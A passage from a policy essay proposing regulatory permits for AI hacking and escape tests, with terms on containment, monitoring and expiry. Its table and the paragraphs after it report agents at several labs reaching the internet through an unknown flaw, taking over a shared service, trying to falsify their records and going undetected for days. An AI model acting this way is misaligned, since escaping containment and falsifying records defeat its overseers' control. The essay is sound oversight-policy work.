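A hacking test can produce three kinds of finding, and each needs a different response. If the filters are weak, the developer can repair them. If the model can take over a network, the developer can't easily remove that ability, so it has to keep its promise to delay the release. If the agents find an unknown flaw in software that other companies use, the developer must tell the software's maker immediately and keep the details secret until a repair is available. The permit should require all three responses, and the regulator should repeat a few of the successful attacks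 to check that the repairs work.

A permit should expire before the facts it was based on change. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. The permit in the example ends after 60 runs or 30 days, whichever comes first. It ends earlier if the developer retrains the model, changes the network or replaces the monitor. Retraining ends the permit because a new version of the model may be only slightly better at most things but much better at escaping.

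The regulator grants the permit with these changes. The developer gets fewer runs than it wanted and no internet access, and it has to pay for an observer.

### What the terms might have caught

The terms would probably have prevented or shortened several of the 2026 incidents. This estimate favors permits, because it assumes that the testers would have needed one and that the regulator would have enforced it.

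| Term | Failure it might have caught | Why it might not have worked |
|---|---|---|
| Named holder and purpose | Confusion between Anthropic and Irregular over who was checking the connection | A name on a form doesn't check the machines |
| Safer test first | AISI's use of the live internet | The regulator might have relied on AISI's advice |
| Matched containment | The unnoticed internet access in Anthropic's and Meta's tests | An inspection before the test could miss a later change |
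| Independent monitoring | OpenAI's restart after agents had taken over a shared service | The observer might have accepted OpenAI's repairs |
| Storage rules | Agents' attempts to falsify their records | Accurate records help only if someone reads them |
| Care for staff | None known | – |
| Incident reports | OpenAI's earlier warning signs in May and June | The regulator might also have underestimated them |
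| Compensation | None, although it would have helped victims afterwards | Victims who noticed nothing would not know to claim |
| Duty to fix or disclose | Agents' repeated attacks on the same service at OpenAI | Repairing one flaw doesn't change how agents behave |
| Expiry date | AISI's reliance on a judgement it had made about older models | Renewals can become automatic |

None of the terms would have revealed the unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet. Removing the shared service would have blocked that route, but a regulator would have had to suspect the service first. Live monitoring might have caught the agents within minutes rather than 12 days.

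The permit also wouldn't have covered the ordinary training tasks that led to the message board at OpenAI, but if every such task required a permit, officials would have to approve much of the AI industry's daily work. A more realistic rule would require a safety case for the whole training system and a report of any escape, whatever task the agent had been given.

### What the permit would cost

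The bank schemes are too slow to copy exactly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about three months after GPT-6 Astra, so a permit that took nine months could arrive after the company had replaced the model. The regulator could save time by approving the laboratory, the monitoring and the insurance once a year. It would then need to consider only the details of each test, perhaps within a week. The Bank of England similarly accredits testers before any bank hires them.

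A company that delays also loses customers if its competitors keep going. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for standards that apply to everyone. A national permit would remove that disadvantage against domestic competitors but not foreign ones.

Small researchers would find the terms much harder to meet than OpenAI would. A university group may have excellent ideas but no £500,000 for insurance, no staff to watch a run overnight and no record of five similar jobs. The European standards make an exception for banks, which can hire testers who fall short of some requirements if the bank manages the extra risk. An AI regulator could similarly let small groups work in a public laboratory that already had the containment, monitoring and insurance. They would still have to compete for time there, and whoever ran the laboratory could turn away its critics.

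It would help to require permits for as few tests as possible. A student who tries hostile prompts on a chatbot, or runs a weak model on a disconnected laptop, shouldn't need one. The full set of terms makes sense for tests of a capable agent with its safeguards off. If the regulator applied them to all adversarial testing, it would probably stop useful research more often than it prevented accidents.

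A permit process can also produce paperwork instead of safety. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits of AI companies could become a "checkbox exercise", and a permit with ten conditions carries the same risk. The applicant writes the safety case and wants it approved. A small regulator might find it easier to request another document than to verify the last one.

Even honest documents can describe only the failures their authors have thought of. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that when a limited number of employees used a model built for long tasks, it failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures, and added monitoring before letting some people use the model again. A regulator who had read the original test results would have had no reason to expect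 the problem. Inspectors should therefore spend much of their time at the test itself, trying to get out of the practice network and setting off the alarms to see who responds.
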